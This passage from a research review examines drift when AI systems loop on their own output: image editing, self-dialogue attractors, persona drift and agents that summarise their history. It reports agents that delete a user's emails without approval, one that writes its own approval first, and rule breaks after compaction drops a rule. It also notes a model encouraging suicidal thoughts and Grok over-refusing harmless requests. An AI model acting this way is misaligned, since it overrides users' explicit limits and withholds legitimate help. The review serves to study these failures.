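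The telephone-game results only partly support the hypothesis. In Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity, but the versions without fine-tuning ended at about the same low level. Safety training may therefore matter less than the original training data, in which most prose is polite and much of the code may be insecure.

Other differences between the experiments could also explain the contrast. Shukla and colleagues started from programs without known flaws, which could only get worse, while the rude comments in the telephone game had plenty of room to improve. Adding features also requires new code, which can contain new flaws, but rephrasing a text doesn't require adding insults. And deleting one line can make a whole program insecure, while making one word milder rarely changes the tone of a whole text.

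A fairer comparison would start from both good and bad examples of prose and code, and ask the model only to rewrite them without changing what they say or do. Running this test on models before and after safety training would show whether that training changes where the rewrites end up. If secure and insecure programs both ended up with a similar number of flaws, repeated rewriting would be moving code towards a default, and training on secure code should lower that number.

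## What happens to images that are regenerated or edited many times?

Image generators also drift, often visibly, when they work from their own output. Subjects disappear, faces become younger, and colours turn harsh. Vats and colleagues compared image loops with Alvin Lucier's re-recorded speech, and they explain this kind of drift with an idea they call neural resonance.

### Neural resonance

A room reinforces some sound frequencies and damps others. Suppose a room keeps one frequency at full strength and reduces another to 90% each time Lucier replays and re-records the tape. After one re-recording, the tape sounds almost unchanged. After 50, the second frequency has fallen to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its original strength. The frequencies that remain depend on the room and hardly at all on what Lucier said.

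Vats and colleagues argue that an image loop does something similar to the features of images. A neural network represents each image as a long list of numbers, so a collection of images forms a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. In neural resonance, the cloud collapses onto a small number of directions, and further rounds leave it there. The researchers estimate how many directions matter with the participation ratio:

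PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Here λ_i is the variance of the cloud in direction i. If ten directions have equal variance, PR is 10. If one direction has 91% of the variance and the other nine have 1% each, PR is about 1.2.

Resonance requires directional contraction, where each round shrinks the variation in most directions, and ergodicity, which makes the result independent of the starting images. Without contraction, the images would keep their variety. CycleGAN lacked ergodicity. Its two models turned photographs of horses into zebras and back 200 times without any randomness, and the images settled into patterns of stripes and texture that depended on the starting image.

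By this definition, the researchers' own version of Lucier's piece doesn't resonate either. They repeatedly filtered a reading of *War and Peace* through the measured acoustics of ten rooms, which adds no randomness, so the comparison with Lucier illustrates contraction but not ergodicity.

In the experiment with a fixed generator, one network extracted features from an image, a diffusion model generated a new image from those features, and the process was repeated with the new image. Handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset stayed recognisable for many rounds but gradually lost fine detail. Colour photographs of cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds from the ImageNet-5 dataset turned into tangled objects over 50 rounds, with only rough traces of the original animal.

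In the experiments that retrained the generator every round, the transition rule changed too. When class labels were the only guidance, the ImageNet-5 pictures had lost most of their recognisable content by the fifth round. The digits stayed identifiable for 100 rounds but became repetitive. Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to digits being more compressible, since describing one takes far fewer features than describing a photograph of a monkey. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in image colour, resolution and amount of training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

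### Small steps, far from the start

The researchers measured the drift with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images by the average and spread of their features. They calculated it between successive rounds and between each round and the original images.

With the fixed generator and handwritten digits, the change per round fell sharply during the first 20 rounds and then stayed low and constant, but the distance from the originals kept rising until about round 200. A tester who looked only at the change per round would have concluded about 180 rounds too early that the loop had settled.

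After round 200 both curves were flat, but the distance from the originals remained large. Once a loop reaches its stationary distribution, the overall distribution of images stops changing, and nothing in the loop returns the images to their original state.

Flat curves are also weak evidence about any single image. The collection would look the same from round to round whether every cat stayed a cat or equal numbers of cats turned into monkeys and monkeys into cats. The rough traces of the original animals that survived for 50 rounds suggest that individual images still depended on the images they started from, even though the distances for the whole collection had levelled off.

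### Loops of captions and pictures

When one model describes a picture and another draws a new picture from the description, only what the description mentions can carry over. The image generator has to fill in the rest, and its defaults can be strong. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2025 study of the image generator Midjourney, found that unrelated prompts Midjourney did not recognise produced nearly the same pictures, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

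Hintze and colleagues ran loops in which Stable Diffusion XL generated images and a model called LLaVA described them in at most 50 words. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. The images changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red.

The researchers measured changes in the descriptions on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. After about 20 steps, each description differed from the previous one by a steady 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the temperature, and the distance from the start levelled off at 0.85 to 0.87. By then the descriptions were far from where they had begun and still changing at every step, but they were not getting any further away.

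The finding that 700 runs ended in twelve families of images calls for some caution. The same method found 14 to 20 families when the researchers grouped the final descriptions from each temperature separately. The full set of runs can't contain fewer motifs than a subset of it, so the number twelve partly reflects the method. The instruction also asked for a description in "vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured dramatic lighting and palatial rooms. The motifs may not be permanent either, since some longer runs occasionally switched from one to another.

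Still, the convergence occurred with more than one pair of models. Hintze and colleagues ran 40 starting prompts through each of the 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models, and the runs again ended in groups of similar images. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per step, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%.

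An earlier experiment seems to contradict this result. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) started from 60 photographs and produced sequences of 40 images by alternately having GPT-4o describe a picture and DALL-E 3 draw one from the description. The pictures moved away from the originals, mostly within the first ten rounds, but did not settle. Pictures from different runs also did not become more alike on average.

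The two results may be compatible. Conde and colleagues give an example in which two nearly identical pictures score 0.51 for similarity and two unrelated ones score 0.20. If their runs had spread evenly over twelve motifs, only about one pair in twelve would have shared a motif, and the average similarity would have risen by about 0.03. Such a small rise could easily go unnoticed in an average over all pairs. The loops also differed in their models, length and how detailed their descriptions were, so convergence may have been weaker in the earlier one.

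Conde and colleagues also checked whether the original subject remained in the image. It did in 68% of runs at generation 10, 50% at generation 20 and 40% at the end. One original photograph showed a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. The child was gone by generation 5, and by generation 19 the image showed robed figures in a circle beneath a glowing mandala.

Some subjects lasted much longer than others. People, trains and apples appeared in about 80% of the images in their runs, but fire hydrants in only 28%. Runs that began with a toilet had the most stable similarity scores, yet the toilet appeared in only about half of the images. The bathroom tended to remain even when the toilet was gone. A safety check based on overall similarity could likewise miss the disappearance of a warning sign from a picture of a factory.

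### How depicted people change

When a description leaves out a person's age or ethnicity, the image generator fills it in. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the result on two photo collections, RAF-DB (close-up faces showing emotions) and PHASE (everyday scenes). A version of LLaVA described each person's emotion or activity, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a new picture from the description. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity.

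| Photographs | People shown | Original | Regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces | Female-presenting | 59% | 92% |
| Happy faces | Aged 40 or over | 25% | 8% |
| Happy faces | Asian-presenting | 16% | 0.7% |
| Happy faces | Black-presenting | 8% | 20% |
| Dance and music | Female-presenting | 23% | 66% |

The shift towards younger people appeared for every emotion and most activities. Not every change followed a stereotype. In sports pictures, which people often associate with men, the share of female-presenting people rose from 9% to 20%.

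These figures come from a single round of description and regeneration, so they don't show a gradual drift. A simple argument explains how one round can be enough. If the description carries no information about gender, the probability that the next picture shows a woman is some fixed number p, whatever the previous picture showed:

K(woman | x) = p for every picture x

The share of women therefore reaches p after one round and stays there. In Markov chain terms, this property of the picture mixes in one step.

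The data for faces come close to this extreme. Dogan and colleagues report agreement between the original and regenerated pictures as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.02 and 0.04 for ethnicity, whatever the emotion, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 for gender. In the everyday scenes, agreement on gender was mostly higher, so some information about gender got through, and further rounds could shift the balance further.

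Dogan and colleagues ran only one round on the full collections because successive pictures and descriptions had been very similar in small trials. But small changes between rounds can add up to a slow drift, as they did with the handwritten digits. Part of the measured shift may also be due to labelling, because the original photographs came with labels, while LLaVA judged the age, gender and ethnicity of people in the new ones.

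The loop did not reliably preserve even the emotion the descriptions were supposed to capture. LLaVA recognised happiness in 84% of the original happy faces but in only 53% of the regenerated ones. For sports, recognition rose from 70% to 82%, perhaps because the new pictures showed more typical sports scenes.

### Editing the same image again and again

An image editor receives the picture along with the instruction, so it doesn't rely on a description for every detail. But many editors regenerate the whole image, including the parts the user didn't ask to change. If a user changes the colour of a car and then adds a tent beside it, such an editor redraws the mountains in the background twice.

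Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Banana*, call one consequence of repeated editing "prior-induced editing drift". Regions outside the requested edit gradually move towards the textures and style that the generator prefers, though each image looks realistic on its own. "Prior" here refers to the generator's default style, which is not necessarily a Bayesian prior.

Ye and colleagues noticed the problem when a score that seemed to show improvement rose from one edit to the next for several image editors. The score compares the background before and after each edit, and is higher when the pixels differ less. They suspect that the background was changing less because it already looked more like the generator's own output.

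To see how this could happen, suppose a background starts 100 units from the look the generator tends to produce, and each edit removes 20% of the remaining distance.

| Edit | Change in this edit | Total change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 89.3 |

By the tenth edit, the background has lost most of what distinguished it from the generator's default, even though the tenth image looks little worse than the ninth.

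Ye and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their test covered 96 sessions of only three edits each. Their own system, which edits a cut-out patch and pastes it back, showed no such rise in the score. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

### Which part of the editor causes the drift

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, instructed image-editing models to change nothing, ten times in a row, to separate drift from the effects of requested edits. An ideal model would return the same image each time, so any change is drift.

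The editors they studied have two main parts. An autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and later turns the latent back into pixels. Between these steps, a diffusion transformer changes the latent according to the instruction. Let z be the latent, G the transformer's step, D the decoding into pixels and E the encoding back into a latent. The total change in one round is then

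E(D(G(z))) − z = [G(z) − z] + [E(D(G(z))) − G(z)]

The first bracket is the transformer's contribution and the second is the autoencoder's. Many researchers had blamed the autoencoder, because repeated compression loses detail, as repeated photocopying does.

Wang and colleagues ran one loop with only the transformer and another with only the autoencoder, using FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. The transformer caused most of the drift in tone, style and overall structure, and this drift accumulated. The autoencoder added a fairly stable error that affected textures and outlines more. Removing the autoencoder between rounds preserved fine detail better but left much of the drift in tone. The autoencoder sometimes kept the colours steadier.

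Saving the image without compression between edits would therefore not solve the problem. The result also fits a pull towards the generator's default, because the transformer is the part that has learned what images should look like. But the experiment measured how far images moved, not whether they converged on a common look.

Some editors caused far more drift than others. After ten requests to change nothing, photographs edited with FLUX.2 Klein scored 0.70 to 0.81 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure. The scores were 0.42 to 0.54 for Seedream 4.0, 0.43 to 0.46 for Qwen Image 2.0, and at most 0.03 for an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, which destroyed nearly all of the original structure.

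Image-editing models still had this problem in October 2026. *MTEdit* (2026) reports that most of the editors it compared, including closed commercial ones, showed growing visual drift over eight edits. In *MT Forcing* (2026), SenseNova-U1.5's score for resisting drift fell from 4.09 to 3.03 over eight edits, and its pictures developed oversaturated light and harsh textures. *ACEdit* (2026) followed each real edit with four requests to leave the image unchanged. Over 20 steps, FLUX.2 Klein accumulated colour shifts and lost detail. All three papers also present training methods that reduce the drift, so it is not inevitable.

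### Identity, stereotypes and prohibited content

A change in a person's apparent ethnicity can be a safety problem. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested several editors on portraits of people from different groups. The editors lightened the person's skin in 62% to 71% of outputs. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The person's apparent race changed in up to 14% of edited portraits of Indian people, compared with 1% for White people.

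These figures appear to describe single edits. If each edit independently had a 14% chance of changing a person's apparent race, and later edits never reversed the change, the chance would reach 78% after ten edits. With a 1% chance per edit, it would be about 10%. The true figures could be much lower if the same few portraits change every time, or if later edits restore the original appearance. Measuring this would require following individual portraits through many edits, and there appear to be no published results of that kind.

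Researchers also do not appear to have directly measured whether repeated editing makes violent, sexual or other prohibited content more or less common. The evidence on image loops concerns identity, style and stereotype.

Hintze and colleagues started their runs from ordinary scenes, such as travellers at sunrise or a person finding an old book in nature, and Vats and colleagues started theirs from digits and animals. Neither study tested whether a loop would remove prohibited content that was present at the start. The generic motifs that Hintze and colleagues found therefore don't show that image loops become safer in the way that rude texts become polite.

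The evidence on identity is strong enough to show a weakness in per-step checks. A classifier that looks for prohibited content would pass a realistic portrait in which the person looks slightly younger or lighter-skinned than in the original. As with rewritten text, comparing each portrait only with the previous one could also miss the drift, and the measured changes might shrink as the drift continued.

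## What happens when a model talks with a copy of itself or builds on its own earlier answers?

When a model talks with a copy of itself, the earlier messages stay in its context, and the same model wrote almost all of them. In repeated image editing, by contrast, each new picture replaces the last.

### The "spiritual bliss" attractor

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open-ended prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness"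 appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training.

The 90% to 100% figure covers only conversations turning to the topic of consciousness. Ko and Geiping apply a similar figure to the whole progression, but the system card says only "most" for the spiritual themes.

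The card reports that about 13% of conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns in automated safety tests that assigned Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one of these conversations, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. Claude began by planning a clandestine network and ended with short lines about emptiness and a "gateless gate". This drift came too late to prevent the harmful text.

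When the two copies could end an open-ended conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual content appeared. This fits an explanation Ko and Geiping take from the blogger Scott Alexander, that each copy slightly intensifies its partner's positive tone. If every reply were 10% warmer than the message before it, warmth would almost double in seven replies and grow 17-fold in 30. But amplification alone would also make a hostile conversation more hostile or a dull one duller, and Anthropic reports no other comparable states. The direction of the drift must therefore come at least partly from the model's defaults.

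### Different models end in different places

Ko and Geiping tested whether other models have their own end points. In each debate, one copy of a model supported a statement and another opposed it, for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics. They converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic, so the remaining differences reflected how the models argued more than what they argued about. The debates started close together, then moved towards a different region for each model. This also happened when both copies were neutral discussants, and repeated runs of selected models returned to similar regions.

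Their numerical measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between the end points of two models by the spread of one model's own end points. Written out, the score for model A is

S(A) = [W(A) + W(B) + D²] / W(A)

where W is the spread of a model's end points, B is the nearest other model, and D is the distance between the two models' average end points. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula can never give a score below 1. Two models with equal spread and the same average end point would score 2. The actual scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence that the regions are real.

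The models also conversed in noticeably different ways. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. Grok 4.1 rarely agreed with its partner, while Nemotron agreed often and forcefully.

When two different models debated, each usually ended part of the way towards its partner's region. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual end point and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Haiku's average covers five partners, but GPT-4.1 nano has only one in the published pairs. The models also moved sideways, away from the line between the two regions, by about 0.8 of the distance between those regions, so averaging two models' usual end points doesn't predict where the pair will end up. Some habits also spread between models. For example, Haiku's partners commented on the conversation more than they did with copies of themselves.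 Testing a model only against its own copies would miss behaviour that it picks up from others.

Models from several developers reach the bliss state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five open-ended dialogues of 60 messages with each of seven models, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the phases. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both come from Anthropic, so something more specific than the company's general approach to training must matter.

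### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model may also follow its instructions less and less, even though they remain in the transcript. In the debates between different models, GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions despite instructions to argue for one side. Some GPT models that were told to oppose a statement came to support it, while Grok kept its position.

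Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found this kind of drift in older models. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, such as to always reply in French. To measure compliance at a given round, the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a program. Across 200 random pairs of instructions, compliance fell as the conversation went on. The model also began to follow its partner's instruction, though it had seen only the text its partner wrote under that instruction.

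Li and colleagues suspect that attention is part of the cause. When a language model chooses the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of weight on the system prompt stayed roughly constant within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. This decline could just coincide with the drift, but increasing the weight on the system prompt did make the models more stable. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews newer studies in which compliance also declined in longer conversations and models returned to their default ways of responding.

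The default itself can also give way. Developers train chat models to respond as a helpful assistant, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured departures from that persona inside three open models. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, while the models played up to 275 characters and while they answered normally. The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

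axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation as other characters

A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual assistant state. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the assistant end, and the ghost and bard roles lie near the other.

The researchers then had other language models play the user in 100 conversations for each type of topic, each up to 15 turns long. All three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

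This drift may depend more on what the user has just said than on how far the model has already drifted. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The two influences are hard to separate, because a user's message also reflects the conversation so far. But if Lu and colleagues are right, a practical question could bring a drifting model back. When two copies of a model talk, each copy's reply is the other's latest user message, and copies deep in a discussion of consciousness are unlikely to ask a practical question.

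### Is an odd attractor a safety failure?

The assistant-axis experiments give some reason to worry about the bliss state. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed activations far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style, much like the late Claude transcripts. In a separate test with harmful questions, models gave more harmful answers when their previous reply lay further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. If the bliss state also lies far from the assistant end, safety training might have less effect there, though the experiments did not include Claude.

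Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested the effect on safety more directly. They asked models 300 harmful science questions, either with no preceding dialogue or after a finished one between two copies of the model. The share of safe answers rose after dialogue in all five models that had room to improve. The increase was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, smaller for Grok, and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. The increase was larger after dialogues that had reached the bliss state, but these came mostly from different models than the other dialogues, so bliss may not be the cause. For DeepSeek, even a dialogue about arithmetic reduced harmful answers. Part of Grok's improvement may be indiscriminate caution, because after a dialogue it refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

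These findings can be reconciled, because characters equally far from the assistant may behave very differently. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The bliss state may be one of the more benign states a model can drift into.

There is no good evidence that the bliss state makes models more willing to help with harmful requests. But it does make a model unreliable when it has a job to do, and that job might be a safeguard. Suppose one copy of a model writes software and another reviews it for security flaws. If the conversation turns into mutual praise, the reviewer no longer catches any flaws, and a classifier that looks for harmful content would flag none of the messages.

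Some changes in the dialogues are also harder to classify. After talking with copies of themselves, the models agreed more with moral relativism and less with mechanistic explanations of the world. A developer may not want a model's stated views to depend on how long it has talked to itself, even if its answers to harmful questions improve.

### Why an answer tends to continue as it began

Writing a single answer is also a loop, in which the model adds one token at each step. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. In the idealised version, the probability that the model gives to the next token of the consistent continuation approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

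Lyu and colleagues argue that this tendency limits what safety training changes. When developers train a model on example refusals, they make each token of the refusal more probable. If a token already has probability p, the training pushes its score up in proportion to

1 − p

Suppose that, before safety training, a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, but gives each later word 98% once the refusal has started. The push from training is one minus the word's probability, so it is 0.95 for the first word and 0.02 for each later one. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to start refusing, and the rest of the refusal follows from the model's existing tendency to continue.

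Real models only partly fit this picture. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions of an answer and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues note that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where the same thing can be said in many ways. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, and the limit in their theorem is too loose to be useful. Safety training therefore probably affects the start of an answer most, but also affects the rest.

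In the two-state loop, consistency means that a safe answer seldom becomes unsafe partway through, but also that an answer that has started to go wrong seldom recovers. Complete refusals give the model no examples of recovery because they are safe throughout. Lyu and colleagues conclude that developers should also train models to switch from unsafe text back to a refusal at any point in an answer.

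Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found little sign that four open models changed course during these steps. The opening of the reasoning usually determined whether the model would refuse or comply, and most individual sentences made no difference to the outcome. With reasoning turned on, no model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models tended to comply too readily, and the fourth tended to refuse too much.

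### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong direction

People usually get better at a simple task as they repeat it, but language models can get worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If a model had the same accuracy p at every step, its chance of a run without errors would fall to 50% after

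H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps. With an accuracy of 99%, H is 69. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Across the models tested, accuracy fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy at turn 100 fell despite their size. The conversations were equally long, so the errors must have caused the additional decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the text in the most likely way, as they were trained to do, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

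An unsafe answer in the transcript might make another more likely in the same way. The experiment doesn't show this, because an arithmetic error doesn't break a safety rule, and safety training may make models more likely to correct an unsafe answer than an arithmetic error.

Even ordinary earlier replies can make a model do worse on a task. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models on 48 tasks with and without their own earlier replies in context. With the replies, GPT-4o-mini's success rate at the end of the task fell from 90% to 69%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 35% to 6%. Mistral often kept responding that it needed more information, even on the last turn, whereas it answered when its earlier replies were removed. Llama-4 Scout's success rate fell by ten percentage points, but this could have been due to chance.

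Reasoning models seem to avoid part of the problem. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. The software removed the reasoning from previous turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. The models may therefore have avoided the errors by not using the earlier answers, which would not be possible in a task where each step must build on earlier work. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier history also helped, but asking them to check their answers solved only part of the problem.

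A model can't as easily ignore the earlier sentences of its current reasoning. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models reflect on an answer they have already reached, they mostly confirm it, which limits their ability to correct a wrong one. But according to *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), models that keep reasoning after reaching a correct answer often lose it.

Models can also check their work less when the context is long. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models started fewer self-checks when unrelated text filled the context. An added instruction to recheck everything improved their accuracy and narrowed the gap between long and short contexts, but rechecking worked better when the researchers first removed the unrelated text. Reasoning therefore appears to protect a model from errors in earlier turns more than from errors in its current line of thought, though the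 evidence for the protection comes from one family of models on one arithmetic task.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI warned in August 2025 that safeguards may weaken in long conversations. A couple had sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had talked with ChatGPT for months. In its statement to Gizmodo, OpenAI did not say how much less reliable the safeguards become, or after how many messages.

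The Decoder reported in October 2025 that an update had raised compliance with OpenAI's rules from 77% to 91% in tests on suicide, and from 50% to 97% in tests on emotional dependence. These figures do not show whether the remaining failures occurred early or late in a conversation, so they are of little use for judging how safety changes with length.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, but a rate can't exceed 100%, so the rate for suicide and self-harm was at most 67% before the update if it grew by half, or at most 50% if it rose by 50 percentage points. Either way, the earlier model failed in at least a third of these cases. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported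 reliability of over 95% in long conversations. The two results don't contradict each other, because the company designed each test around difficult cases and the two sets may have differed.

The 2026 tests also measured whether a model could connect a request to earlier messages that changed the request's meaning, which is different from gradual decay. A model could fail such a test by overlooking a warning sign 40 messages back, even if it was still just as likely to refuse openly dangerous requests.

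Length alone does not always weaken safeguards. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiment, models answered harmful questions more safely after a 60-message dialogue with a copy of themselves. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' simulated therapy-like conversations moved models away from the assistant persona within 15 turns. A fair test of length would compare responses to the same request at the start of a conversation and after many turns on different subjects.

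Models that work alone for hours or days must also follow instructions they received long before. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained a model to remember them better, and that model stayed aligned for longer, but OpenAI did not publish figures for either the problem or the improvement.

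## Do rules survive when an agent repeatedly summarises its own history?

In a long session, an agent may compact its context many times, and a rule the user gave at the start has to survive each summary.

### Why compaction is a loop

Before each call to the model, the agent's software builds an input from a fixed prompt, the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a file. The input grows with every step. Once it passes a set limit, the software asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far, then replaces the old messages with the summary.

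Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the summary after t compactions as

M(t) = C(P, M(t−1), H(t), R(t))

Here C is the model that writes the summary, P is the fixed prompt, M(t−1) is the previous summary, H(t) is the messages since that summary, and R(t) is the latest exchange, which the agent keeps word for word. The agent continues from P, M(t) and R(t).

The next summary can draw on M(t) but not on H(t). If a rule appeared only in H(t) and M(t) leaves it out, later summaries will normally lack it too, so the rule's absence is close to an absorbing state. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a rule that is still there, the rule has about a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions (0.9^10).

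*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all build later summaries on earlier ones. The full transcript often remains in storage, and summarising it afresh each time could restore a rule that an earlier summary dropped. But Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that shortening 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes for every user message.

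Once a summary drops a fact, the agent can recover it only from a source outside the chain of summaries. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent received ten facts at the start of a session, and its history was then summarised 108 times. The first summary contained none of the facts, and neither did 105 of the others. The remaining two contained all ten, so the agent must have found them elsewhere, perhaps in a file. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) compared a system that could look up dropped facts with one that relied on summaries alone. Recall was about 95% with lookup and between 33% and 56% with summaries alone, although a single-turn test had shown no difference between the two systems.

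### What happens when a summary drops a rule

Chen tested nine rules, including the ban on outside email. Five were company policies, such as a $100 spending limit and a requirement to write emails in English. The other four were safety norms, such as not deleting a production database and not reading a secret login key. At the end of each session, a program checked whether the agent's tool call did what the rule forbade.

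The main experiment used seven models and had 1,323 sessions, 189 for each condition. A single compaction raised the violation rate from zero to 30%.

A judge model then checked which summaries still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% when the rule had survived and 38% when it had not. These figures include sessions from a separate part of the study that tested deliberate interference, but three judge models recounted 81 compacted sessions and found almost the same rates, 0% and 40%.

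Summaries that drop a rule might also be worse in other ways, so Chen added the policy back to a summary that had left it out. The rate at which GLM-5.1 broke the rule fell from 60% to 0%. GLM-5.1 also broke no rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause the violations.

Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points on average, but violations of safety norms by only 6. The increase ranged from 33 to 67 points across the individual policies and from 0 to 14 across the norms. Models already learn the norms in safety training, but no part of their training teaches them that a particular company deploys software only in one region. A developer who tests only the safety norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

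Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They modelled their test on a real incident in which an agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after compaction. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told to. The software compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then sent messages such as "Continue" without ever approving a deletion.

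The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 25 sessions, the instruction to wait was still in the summary, and the agent deleted emails in two of them (8%). It did so in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones, because the researchers wrote only 20 summaries and continued each one five times.

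Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the deletion tool while asking for confirmation.

### What decides whether a summary keeps the rule

Summaries usually have room for a rule. A typical rule in Chen's experiment takes about 47 tokens, and the summaries that Wang and colleagues measured averaged between about 300 and 860. The difficulty is that the model must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. A rule about outside email, for example, looks irrelevant while the agent is sorting files. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as a prediction about future relevance and attributes roughly 90% of the failures in its tests to omissions.

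Shorter summaries are less likely to keep a rule. When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

Longer histories have a similar effect, because their summaries are hardly any longer. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of different lengths. On agent histories of 10,000 tokens, the best summaries kept about 90% of the rules, but at 100,000 tokens one of the better set-ups kept only 36%. Compacting earlier would save more rules each time but require more compactions. If a summary of a short history keeps a rule 90% of the time and the agent needs ten such summaries in a row, the rule has a 35% chance of surviving, almost the same as with one summary of the long history. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't settle which schedule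 is better.

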